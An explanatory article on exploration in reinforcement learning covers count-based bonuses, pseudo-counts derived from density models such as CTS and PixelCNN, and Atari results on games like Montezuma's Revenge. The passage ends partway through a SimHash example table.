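# Exploration in non-tabular reinforcement learning: how agents extend uncertainty to observations they have never seen

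## Why can an agent not simply count what it has seen?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the correct answers. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that such a program gathers its own data, so it learns only about the parts of its world that it visits. Exploration is the problem of choosing actions that lead to informative places. Good solutions exist when the possible situations are few enough to list in a table. In non-tabular problems there are too many to list, as with every image a camera might record. The program almost never meets the same situation twice, so it needs a learned function to carry knowledge from one situation to another.

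### Agents, rewards and values

The agent is the program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward and a new state. Many tasks come in episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as one game from the opening screen to the last lost life. The agent tries to maximise its total future reward. When a task has no natural end, the usual practice is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

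The value function gives the expected total future reward from a state, or from taking a given action in that state, in which case it is written $Q(s,a)$. An agent that knew the true $Q$ for the best possible behaviour would not need to explore, since it could always pick the action with the highest $Q$.

Q-learning estimates that function from experience. After each step it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This update is based on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its successors. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates Watkins and Dayan's 1992 theorem that the estimates converge to the true optimal values, provided the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The theorem does not specify how to arrange those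 visits. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table of estimates with a neural network that takes in screen images. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the network learns from random samples of a large store of past steps.

### What random actions cost

An agent that only exploits what it has learned always takes the action it estimates to be best, so it may never discover that a neglected action is better. Trying other actions can reveal this, but the agent gives up reward it could have had. The most common compromise, which DQN used, is $\epsilon$-greedy, where the agent takes the action it estimates to be best with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks one at random.

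In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call this kind of random perturbation dithering and show its weakness with a small problem now known as DeepSea. The problem is a grid of *N* by *N* cells. The agent starts in the top-left cell and moves down one row per step, going either left or right, so an episode lasts *N* steps. Each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/*N*. The bottom-right corner holds a chest containing either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, and the agent does not initially know which. To open it, the agent must go right at all *N* steps.

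The two actions are unlabeled, and which one moves right varies from cell to cell. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), which uses a current version of the test, explains that otherwise an agent could happen upon the answer by always choosing the same action.

An agent that flips a coin at each step reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$. For *N* = 20 that is about one episode in a million, and for *N* = 50 about one in $10^{15}$. An $\epsilon$-greedy agent can do worse. After it receives the small penalty for moving right in a cell, it estimates that left is better there, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it then goes right in that cell one time in twenty.

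By contrast, an agent that assumes there is treasure until it learns otherwise goes right wherever it knows which action does so, and guesses elsewhere. In each episode, it learns which action goes right in at least one more cell of the diagonal, so it needs at most *N* episodes, and (*N* + 1)/2 on average. For *N* = 20, that is ten or eleven episodes on average, compared with a million.

Osband and colleagues also consider a myopic agent, which explores only when the very next observation will be informative. Once it has learned which action goes right in the first cell, it has nothing more to learn there, and because moving right still carries a penalty, it stops doing so. The problem requires deep exploration, which means acting now, even at a loss, to reach a place several steps away where the agent can learn something.

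DeepSea is a toy problem designed to penalize dithering, or exploring through random actions, but many tasks do not penalize it. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) observes that random actions work well enough when rewards are frequent. When a reward requires a long and specific sequence of actions, the expected time to find it randomly grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

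### Where the count comes from

Optimism was easy in DeepSea because only one fact was in doubt. A general method needs to measure how wrong each estimate might be, and for this the visit count *N* is the natural tool. (From here on, *N* means a number of visits, not the size of a grid.)

Suppose an action pays a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent has tried it *N* times. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, guarantees that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true mean lies within

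$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the observed average. At 95 per cent confidence the margin is 0.14 after 100 tries and 0.07 after 400. Four times the data buys half the margin, which is what it means for an interval to shrink as $N^{-1/2}$.

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, built an algorithm on this fact. They named it MBIE-EB, for model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus. For every state and action the agent stores the count $N(s,a)$, the average reward $\hat R(s,a)$, and the fraction of occasions $\hat T(s'|s,a)$ on which each next state $s'$ followed. It then solves

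$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

and takes the action with the highest $Q$. Without its last term this is the ordinary Bellman equation, with estimates in place of the true rewards and transitions. The last term is the exploration bonus, extra reward for trying what the agent has seldom tried, and the constant $\beta$ sets its size. Since $Q$ stands on both sides, a large bonus in a distant state also raises the value of the states on the way there. An agent of this kind will cross ten familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one.

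Strehl and Littman proved two things about it. With $\beta$ set to

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S||A|m/\delta)}{2}},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and *m* is the number of visits after which the agent treats a pair as known, the computed $Q$ stays at or above the true optimal value everywhere, with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The agent is therefore optimistic throughout. Next, consider the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that looks best under this optimism. Either it is nearly as good as it looks, and then it is nearly optimal, or it has a fair chance of leading to some pair with fewer than *m* visits. The second case uses up visits, and there are only so many to use up. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy falls short of the optimum by more than a margin *d* on at most roughly

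$$\frac{|S|^2|A|}{d^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The theorem puts no limit on when those bad steps occur, only on how many there are.

The bound is an advance because it is polynomial, while dithering can take exponentially many steps. It is nearly useless as a forecast, though. For 400 states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and *d* = 0.1, it is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ steps, while the best lower bound Strehl and Littman could cite is 160,000. They expected tighter analysis to narrow the gap, and reported that the algorithm did well in practice.

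Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no algorithm can have even this guarantee if its bonus fades faster, staying below a constant times 1/*N*. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), by Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, uses this result. Intuitively, after 100 visits the margin of error has fallen to a tenth of its original width but a 1/*N* bonus has fallen to a hundredth, so an agent that had bad luck early on can drop a good action too soon.

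### Ignorance and chance

If a slot machine pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, an agent that has pulled it 10,000 times knows the average payout to within about 0.014 but cannot predict the next pull any better than the first. Uncertainty about the average is called epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more experience removes it. The uncertainty about the next pull is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the environment that no amount of experience removes. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) ties epistemic uncertainty to how sufficiently the agent has learned and aleatoric uncertainty to the environment's intrinsic randomness.

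Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to explore. The bonus $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ tracks it, since the bonus shrinks toward zero as the agent keeps playing the slot machine, however random the payouts are. With other signals, it is easy to confuse epistemic uncertainty with chance in the outcomes. Osband and colleagues warn about this in distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole spread of possible returns instead of the average. That spread reflects chance and does not shrink to zero as data accumulate, so an agent that explored wherever the spread was wide could keep playing the slot machine forever.

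### When every count is zero

Counting visits to states is useful only if states recur. A frame from the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console that researchers adopted as a test bed, has 210 by 160 pixels with seven bits each, so more than $10^{70,000}$ different images are possible. Even when Bellemare and colleagues reduced each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey, about $10^{1,593}$ images remained possible. Games produce only a tiny fraction of these, but still far more than an agent will see in a training run of, say, 200 million frames.

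In the game *Freeway*, the player steers a chicken across a busy road. Each time the chicken gets across, the cars are in different places, so the frame is new even if the chicken has crossed before. Similarly, a robot that reads its joint angles to several decimal places will rarely get exactly the same readings twice.

When almost every count is zero, MBIE-EB gives almost every state-action pair the same optimistic starting value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The thousandth crossing of the road gets the same value as the first sight of an entirely new place, so the agent cannot rank new observations by novelty. The theoretical guarantee also becomes uninformative, because the bound grows with $|S|^2$ and $|S|$ is astronomically large. Bellemare and colleagues give this as the reason count-based methods had played no part in the successes of deep reinforcement learning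 up to 2016, when most practical systems still relied on simple rules like $\epsilon$-greedy.

A replacement for the count has to be high for unfamiliar observations and fall at about the right rate as experience accumulates. If it falls too fast, the agent stops exploring too early; if it falls too slowly, the agent keeps returning to places where it has nothing left to learn. The replacement must also extend to similar observations, so that after a thousand road crossings the next one is familiar but a new screen is still novel. This is the hardest requirement, because the designer or the algorithm has to decide which observations are similar, a decision that doesn't arise in tabular theory. The learning algorithm also has to pass uncertainty back through time, as the Bellman equation does with the bonus, or the agent will never set out to explore a place many steps away.

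### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has been the standard test of such replacements. The player guides an explorer through chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding deadly creatures and traps. The first level has 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, work out that finishing it requires collecting at least three of the four keys and visiting at least 15 rooms.

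In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is the key in the first room, about 70 decisions from the start. Salimans and Chen break the route into a ladder, a rope, a second ladder, a jump over a rolling skull and a third ladder, and the chance of reaching the key is the product of the chances of completing each part. Uniformly random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. The game poses the same exploration problem as DeepSea, but the agent observes images.

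Salimans and Chen also supplied good evidence that finding the route is the main difficulty. They recorded one human game and began the agent's episodes near the end of the recording, moving the starting point back towards the opening as the agent succeeded. With little exploration left to do, a standard learning algorithm scored 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording. Training took 50 billion frames. When the game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score dropped to 10,000, so part of what it had learned was one particular path.

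Those results are old, but the game is still hard. In Lintunen and Machado's comparison of agents after 200 million frames, DQN and Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, both have a median score of 0, even though they ran under settings that may have favoured them. DreamerV3, which learns partly from experience it imagines with a model of the game, reaches 2,524. Lintunen and Machado's own agent, Wayfarer, reaches 5,108 by discovering skills that last many steps, without any visit count. The human reference score is 4,753, which is low compared with expert high scores. Salimans and Chen put those at more than ten times their own score of 71,500.

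Because points are so rare, the number of rooms an agent has entered is often more informative than its score. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues trained DQN agents with and without an exploration bonus based on a pseudo-count, a generalised visit count which they derived from a model of each frame's probability. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had seen two rooms and the agent with it had seen 15.

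## How does a density model yield a count for an observation never seen before?

The bonus that took a DQN agent through 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* came from a density model, which is trained on past observations and assigns a probability to any observation, including one it has never seen. A low probability is not enough to show that a frame is novel, because every frame has a minute probability, and a frame can be improbable either because the agent has seldom been there or because the place is full of random detail. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al.) instead measures how much the probability rises when the model trains on the same frame once more. The rise is large if the model has seen no similar frames and tiny if it has seen a thousand.

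### Two equations, two unknowns

Write $\rho(s)$ for the model's probability for an observation $s$ before training on it, and $\rho'(s)$ for its probability immediately afterwards. Now suppose the model behaved like a frequency table, with some count $\hat N(s)$ and some total $\hat n$ behind its probabilities. One more sighting would add one to both:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{\hat N(s)}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho'(s) = \frac{\hat N(s)+1}{\hat n+1}.$$

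The model supplies both probabilities, which leaves two equations in two unknowns. Putting $\hat N = \rho\hat n$ into the second gives $\rho'(\hat n + 1) = \rho\hat n + 1$, so $\hat n = (1-\rho')/(\rho'-\rho)$ and

$$\hat N(s) = \frac{\rho(s)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(s)\bigr)}{\rho'(s)-\rho(s)}.$$

If a frame has probability 0.02 and one more sighting raises it to 0.03, then $\hat n = 0.97/0.01 = 97$ and the pseudo-count is $\hat N = 0.02 \times 97 = 1.94$. The probability rises as it would in a table of 97 observations, about two of them this frame. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196. Both frames start at 0.02, so only the size of the rise distinguishes the new frame from the familiar one.

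There is a shortcut. The prediction gain is the rise in the logarithm of the probability,

$$PG(s) = \ln\rho'(s) - \ln\rho(s),$$

and dividing the top and bottom of the pseudo-count by $\rho$ gives $\hat N = (1-\rho')/(e^{PG}-1)$. For a whole screen $\rho'$ is practically zero, and $1/(e^{PG}-1)$ is all one needs. In the first example the shortcut gives 2 instead of 1.94.

When the density model is a frequency table, with $\rho = N/n$, the true count and true total satisfy the two equations, so the formula returns $N$ exactly. Adding one to every tally in the table gives unseen observations a count too. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) does this with a predictor for four possible labels. After $t$ observations, the predictor gives a label seen $N$ times the probability $(N+1)/(t+4)$, and the label's pseudo-count is exactly $N+1$.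 A label that has never appeared therefore has a pseudo-count of 1 and earns the full bonus of $1/\sqrt{1}$.

The formula requires the model to be what Bellemare and colleagues call learning-positive, meaning that training on an observation never lowers its probability. If the probability fell from 0.03 to 0.02, the pseudo-count would be −2.94, and a bonus of one over its square root would be undefined. If the probability did not change, the count would be infinite and the bonus zero. A frequency table is always learning-positive, but a neural network may not be.

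### From pixels to counts

For Atari frames, Bellemare and colleagues used a model called CTS, named after the context tree switching algorithm it is built on. The model goes through the 42 by 42 grid of grey pixels in order and predicts each one from up to four earlier neighbours, with a separate predictor for each screen position. The probability of the frame is the product of the 1,764 pixel probabilities. CTS is a crude image model, but its predictors work by counting, so it learns very fast.

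The prediction gain of a frame is the sum of the gains of its pixels, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every pixel in a frame is familiar and contributes a gain of 0.00001, for a total of 0.018. The pseudo-count is then about 56, even if that exact arrangement of pixels has never occurred. If one pixel is instead surprising, with a gain of 0.5, the pseudo-count drops to about 1.5. The count for a new frame therefore comes from the counts of its parts, and the least familiar parts affect it most. Those parts may not be the ones that matter for the game, since the density model alone determines which frames resemble each other.

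Bellemare and colleagues tested the method on *Freeway*. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and pressing "up" for 250,000 frames, starting with a waiting period. They tracked the pseudo-count for the chicken reaching the top of the screen, which happens only in the "up" periods, and the pseudo-count for the starting position for comparison.

The first time the chicken reached the top, the pseudo-count for that position was almost zero. It then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, but stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. It also rose slightly during the third period, when the chicken was only waiting, because frames of the two positions share most of their pixels. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and had crossed 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were in the same order, but they were only a fraction of the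 true counts and did not preserve the ratio between them.

### Why the count drifts

The gap in *Freeway* is predictable. Let $\mu(s)$ be the frequency with which $s$ occurs in the long run. Let $r$ be the limit of $\rho/\mu$, which measures how far the model's probability is off. Let $\dot r$ be the limit of $(\rho'-\rho)/(\mu'-\mu)$, which compares the model's reaction to one more sighting with the reaction of a frequency table. If both limits exist and $\dot r$ is above zero, Bellemare and colleagues proved that

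$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\hat N(s)}{N(s)} = \frac{r}{\dot r}\cdot\frac{1-\mu r}{1-\mu}.$$

For a rare observation, the last fraction is close to 1, which leaves the model's accuracy divided by its speed. A model with correct probabilities that reacts twice as strongly as a table therefore gives about half the true count.

Each new observation changes a frequency table's probabilities by an amount that shrinks as $1/n$, because it is one among $n$. If a model learns at any other rate, its pseudo-counts stop matching the true counts, even if its probabilities are perfect. Suppose a model moves each probability a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what has just happened at every step. Its pseudo-count is then $\rho(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. An observation that occurs once in a hundred steps has a true count of 10,000 after a million steps. With $\alpha = 1/n$, its pseudo-count is also about 10,000.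 With $\alpha = n^{-2/3}$, a rate at which the probabilities still converge to the right values, the pseudo-count is about 100, and its ratio to the true count keeps falling towards zero. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.001, the pseudo-count is about 10 and never grows again, so the bonus never fades. A neural network trained at a constant learning rate is closest to this last case.

These results concern the infinitely long run. For finite times, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) showed in *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* that if the model's probabilities, and the changes in them, stay within constant factors of a frequency table's, the pseudo-count stays within a constant factor of the true count. They also worked out how errors in the count affect MBIE-EB, the algorithm with the $\beta/\sqrt N$ bonus. A bonus twice the proper size multiplies the bound on the number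 of bad steps by four. A bonus that is too small weakens the guarantee itself, and the agent may never find the good policy, so when in doubt it is safer to make the bonus too large.

However, generalisation can make pseudo-counts too large. For example, a density model might give every cell in a ten-cell room the same probability. After 100 steps, 50 of them in this room, each cell has a probability of 0.05, and one more visit to the room raises it to about 0.0505. The pseudo-count of each cell is then 96, although its true count is about five and the whole room has had only 50 visits. If 90 of the 100 steps had been in the room, each cell's pseudo-count would be 827, more than eight times the total number of steps.

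Ali Taïga and colleagues traced this inflation to the second of the two equations, which assumes that a visit adds one to a single observation and one to the total. This model shares every visit among ten cells, so the total should rise by ten. With that correction, the pseudo-count equals the number of visits to the room, which is 50 in the first case. The corrected formula requires updating the model twice at each step, and it made no noticeable difference when they tested both versions in a grid of nine rooms. The inflation matters most when an agent spends most of its time among observations that the model treats as alike, because the bonus can then vanish long before the agent has learned enough.

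### Information gain, and why 1/N is too little

Before pseudo-counts, a separate line of work called intrinsic motivation used exploration bonuses to reward an agent for learning something. One standard measure of learning is information gain, which is defined over a collection of candidate models, each weighted by its plausibility. An observation shifts the weights, and the information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old, a measure of how far they moved. Information gain is usually impractical to compute for a complex model.

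Bellemare and colleagues connected the two traditions. For a weighted mixture of learning-positive models,

$$IG(s) \le PG(s) \le \frac{1}{\hat N(s)} \quad\text{and}\quad PG(s) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat N(s)}}.$$

The first inequality holds because the prediction gain equals the information gain plus two nonnegative terms. The others follow from the pseudo-count formula, which gives $1/\hat N = (e^{PG}-1)/(1-\rho')$. This is at least $e^{PG}-1$, and $e^x - 1$ is at least both $x$ and $x^2$ for any $x \ge 0$. In the example with probabilities 0.02 and 0.03, the prediction gain is 0.41, $1/\hat N$ is 0.52 and $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is 0.72.

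A bonus of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ is never smaller than one that rewards immediate information gain. The gap widens with experience, because the information gain falls at least as fast as $1/\hat N$. That is too fast for a guarantee like MBIE-EB's. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) proves that if a bonus is at most $\beta/N^p$ for some $p > 1/2$, there is an environment where the agent, with probability above 0.15, stays worse than optimal by a fixed margin for an unlimited number of steps.

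The proof uses two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent does not know. The second always pays a known amount slightly below 3/4, say 0.71. Let the bonus be $1/N$. After 22 pulls of the first machine, there is a 16 per cent chance that it has paid out 14 times or fewer. Its average is then at most 0.64, and the bonus adds 0.05. The total is less than 0.71, so the agent switches to the second machine. It never switches back, because the estimate for the first machine changes only when the agent pulls it. With 14 payouts and a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, the total would have been about 0.85, and the agent would have kept pulling the first machine.

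The result is narrower than it may sound. Kolter and Ng proved it in a paper that mainly recommends a $1/N$ bonus. On all but a limited number of steps, their algorithm provably acts almost as well as an agent that starts from given prior beliefs and plans optimally a fixed number of steps ahead. Such an agent is right to give up on the first machine if further trials are unlikely to gain enough reward within those steps to justify them. In a toy problem with five states, their algorithm collected more reward than MBIE-EB when each used its best setting of $\beta$.

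The case against $1/N$ bonuses also doesn't carry over to exploration without rewards. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that first explore without rewards and must then plan for any reward function they are given. With a bonus scaling as $1/N$, the bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows with the cube of the episode length, whereas the best earlier bound grew with the fourth power. The slot-machine trap depends on a sure reward that draws the agent away, which this setting lacks.

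### The Atari results of 2016

To use the pseudo-count, Bellemare and colleagues added

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(s) + 0.01}}$$

to the game's reward at every step. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite, at no more than 0.5, when the count is zero. They trained a variant of DQN on five games that $\epsilon$-greedy agents explore badly. *Montezuma's Revenge* gave the most dramatic result. The agent averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, when one run was consistently scoring 6,600. Most published agents up to then had averaged close to zero.

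A second experiment tested A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent play in parallel and share what they learn, on 60 games. Bellemare and colleagues counted a game as a failure if the trained agent did not score at least 50 per cent more than random play. A3C failed on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

The bonus helped in some games but hurt in others. With the emulator randomly repeating actions, A3C with the bonus had the best average score in 24 games, plain A3C in 26 and DQN in 8. In *Zaxxon* the bonus raised the score from 121 to 7,956, but in *Up and Down* it cut the score from 34,363 to 8,706. When a random policy already explores well, extra reward for novelty helps little and can distract the agent.

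The same experiment helps check the theory about $1/N$. Bellemare and colleagues compared bonuses of $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$, $1/\hat N$ and the prediction gain itself, tuning the scale of each separately. The prediction gain was strong at first. After 50 million frames the three were level, and after 200 million $1/\sqrt{\hat N}$ was ahead of the prediction gain, while $1/\hat N$ did poorly. This order would make sense if the faster-fading bonuses stop the agent exploring too soon. Bellemare and colleagues suspected that the $1/\hat N$ bonus did this, but wanted more experiments.

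These scores are now out of date. Wayfarer, which uses no visit count, has a median score on *Montezuma's Revenge* higher than that average, and later controlled comparisons have changed estimates of how much the bonus helps across Atari as a whole.

### Putting a neural network in place of CTS

If the quality of the count depends on the density model, a better model should improve exploration. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* using PixelCNN, a neural network that also predicts an image pixel by pixel but can use far more of the preceding pixels. The theory conflicted with the normal way of training such a network in nearly every respect.

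In the theory, the model trains on each observation exactly once, in the order in which it occurs. Neural networks usually train on random batches from a large store instead, because a stream of near-identical frames tends to make them forget older ones. Ostrovski and colleagues found that, with some tuning, PixelCNN learned about as reliably from the raw stream. This also saved computation, because the update that yields $\rho'$ also trains the model. Computing a bonus still takes two evaluations and an update of the network at every step of the game, so they cut the network from 15 processing blocks with 128 channels each to two blocks with 16.

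The learning rate was harder to reconcile. Pseudo-counts that grow in proportion to real counts need a prediction gain that falls as $1/n$. PixelCNN trained best at a constant rate of 0.001, and at a constant rate the gain never dies away. Ostrovski and colleagues left the training alone and shrank the gain afterwards, multiplying it by $c\,n^{-1/2}$ with $c = 0.1$. Finally, a network can overshoot and lower the probability of the frame it has just trained on, which violates the learning-positive condition. They replaced any negative gain by zero, written $(PG)_+$. The corrected pseudo-count is

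$$\hat N_n(s) = \Bigl(\exp\bigl(c\,n^{-1/2}\,(PG_n(s))_+\bigr) - 1\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying the raw gain by $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the training step, is a practical fix that makes the pseudo-count less like a true count. The power $-1/2$ was chosen because it gave the best results on hard games. If the raw gain for some kind of frame levels off, the pseudo-count grows with $\sqrt n$ rather than with $n$. The pseudo-count also depends on when the frame appears. A frame with a raw gain of 0.41 gets a pseudo-count of about 2,500 at step 10,000 and about 25,000 at step one million, however new it is.

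It still worked well. Ostrovski and colleagues compared DQN agents with the two bonuses on 57 Atari games, and the agent with PixelCNN reached the higher maximum score in 52. Results were more mixed in the seven games with the sparsest rewards. The scores below are the highest within 150 million frames, averaged over three runs, and those for plain DQN come from earlier published results.

| Game | DQN | DQN with CTS bonus | DQN with PixelCNN bonus |
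|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| *Gravitar* | 473 | 498 | 859 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 3,706 | 2,514 |
| *Pitfall!* | −286 | 0 | 0 |
| *Private Eye* | 147 | 8,359 | 15,807 |
| *Solaris* | 3,483 | 2,864 | 5,502 |
| *Venture* | 163 | 82 | 1,356 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game everyone watched, the older and cruder model was ahead. On *Pitfall!* neither bonus earned a single point.

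Ostrovski and colleagues looked for the source of PixelCNN's advantage over CTS in its prediction gains, which were smaller and steadier from frame to frame, with sharper peaks at rare events. The exploration bonus therefore did less harm in easy games and gave a clearer signal in hard ones. Part of the advantage might have come from PixelCNN applying the same pattern detectors everywhere on the screen. To check, they built a version of CTS that shares its predictors across positions. It matched PixelCNN in games with frequent rewards, such as *Q\*bert*, but was no better than ordinary CTS in *Gravitar*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*, where the accuracy of the density model did matter.

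The constant learning rate also had an unplanned side effect. Because the model keeps tracking recent data, a change of room always produces a small gain, however often the agent has made the trip. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent routinely went back to one side of a room with torches, where there was nothing to collect. A bonus based on true counts would have faded with repeated visits. Ostrovski and colleagues thought these lasting rewards were useful as milestones on a long route. When they raised the scale of the bonus ten- or a hundredfold, individual runs reached record peaks, including 39,000 points in *Private Eye*, but training could become unstable. Agents that received only the bonus, without the game's own reward, still learned to score well.

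### The mixed Monte Carlo update

Both the 2016 and the 2017 agents had a second ingredient that accounted for much of their performance. When an agent enters a new room and collects a bonus, the first Q-learning update raises only the value of the step just before the door. The information must travel back one step at a time over many updates to affect a choice made seventy decisions earlier, and the bonus shrinks with every visit in the meantime.

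The Monte Carlo return is the discounted sum of all the rewards that actually followed a step until the end of the episode, so it credits every earlier step at once. The mixed Monte Carlo update blends the two:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[(1-\eta)\,\delta + \eta\,\delta_{MC}\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\delta$ is the difference between the Q-learning target and the current estimate, $\delta_{MC}$ is the difference between the Monte Carlo return and the current estimate, and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, sets the blend. The price is that the return reflects whatever the agent happened to do in that episode, mistakes included. Blending it in makes learning noisier and can stop the estimates from settling on the optimal values.

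Bellemare and colleagues had noted in an appendix that, without the mixed update, their agent with the bonus still explored much more than the one without it, but the network's good value estimates did not last and performance soon collapsed. Ostrovski and colleagues separated the effects of the bonus and the update by training DQN with both, with neither, and with each alone, using a PixelCNN for the bonus. In *Bank Heist* and *Time Pilot*, the update alone accounted for most or all of the improvement over DQN. In *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Breakout*, the update alone accounted for most of the drop in performance. In *H.E.R.O.*, the gains from the bonus and the update added up. In the hardest games with sparse rewards, neither gave a significant benefit alone, but the agent with both learned fast and scored high.

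The 52 wins are a fair comparison of density models, since both agents used the mixed update. They are hard to interpret as evidence about counting in general, because each agent differs from plain DQN in both the bonus and the mixed update, and in many games the bonus mattered less.

Another experiment supports the view that speed of propagation was the bottleneck. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the PixelCNN bonus to Reactor, a stronger agent that uses the Retrace algorithm to learn from several steps at a time. The bonus helped Reactor in a wide range of games, but the agent could not make full use of it in games with the sparsest rewards. Retrace cuts a sequence short when the agent's current policy would be unlikely to repeat it. Ostrovski and colleagues suspected that this discards the rare lucky sequences from which an exploring agent has most to learn, but they did not test that explanation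 separately.

### What became of density-based counts

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) was the first paper to check a neural pseudo-count against a known true count on images. It used pictures of a 42 by 42 grid, in which every visit could be recorded. After 100,000 steps, PixelCNN's bonuses were on the wrong scale, and states the agent had visited once got the same bonus as states it had visited 25 times, where the true bonuses would be 1 and 0.2. The paper proposes a rival method, the coin-flip network, so its comparison probably doesn't show PixelCNN at its best. Still, one would expect this kind of failure from a constant learning rate and a correction tuned for Atari scores. In the paper's own runs of *Montezuma's Revenge*, PixelCNN did about as well as the rival bonuses, so a bonus can evidently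 help in that game without being an accurate count.

They also listed the requirement that the model give probabilities that sum to one. Many powerful image models do not meet this requirement, though it had not been a problem for Ostrovski and colleagues.

Recent work on language models has mostly avoided density models because of the computation they require. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) rejects them as impractical because they must satisfy the learning-positive condition and need a powerful model. *Count Counts* (2025) calls them resource-intensive, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) cites the computation needed to update them continually. All three use coin-flip networks instead.

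Simple density estimates still work when the space is small. *SUN* (2026), a method that steers an agent towards goals it has seldom reached, estimates a goal's count from the number of past goals within a fixed radius of it. In nearly every environment where the comparison was possible, agents trained on these estimates covered the space about as well as agents trained on true counts. The exception was when the radius was too small. Almost every goal then had a count of one, as almost every frame does when an Atari agent counts frames in a table. This problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows, because the share of past data that falls inside a ball of fixed radius shrinks exponentially.

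## What decides which observations count as similar?

When an agent visits one frame, the pseudo-counts of other frames can also rise, and the density model alone determines by how much. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare and colleagues noted that they had not addressed this question. Every density model implies a measure of distance between observations, but the method does not ensure that this distance suits the task.

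In the game *Q\*bert*, the player jumps around a pyramid of cubes, and at the end of a level the colours change dramatically while the task stays the same. In 2015 Stadie, Levine and Abbeel gave an agent a bonus for situations whose outcome it predicted badly, using a compressed version of the screen. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Sasikumar, 2017), the agent received large bonuses everywhere on the second level because the colours were new, and it scored lower than a plain $\epsilon$-greedy agent. Sasikumar compares this to a diner who looks for something new by travelling across town and ends up in another Chinese restaurant.

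### Counting buckets

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, went back to a plain table of counts. A hash function $\phi$ assigns every observation to a bucket, the agent counts its visits to each bucket, and the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}$. Their simplest hash function was SimHash,

$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}\bigl(A\,g(s)\bigr),$$

where $g(s)$ is a list of numbers describing the observation and $A$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. The designer draws the entries of $A$ at random from a normal distribution and then leaves them alone. Each row gives one number when multiplied by the observation, and the code keeps only its sign. Here is an invented case with $k=3$ and observations of two numbers each:

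| Row of *A* | (2, 1) | (2.2, 0.9) | (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 1.75 | −2 |
| (−0.3, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.06 | 1.9 |
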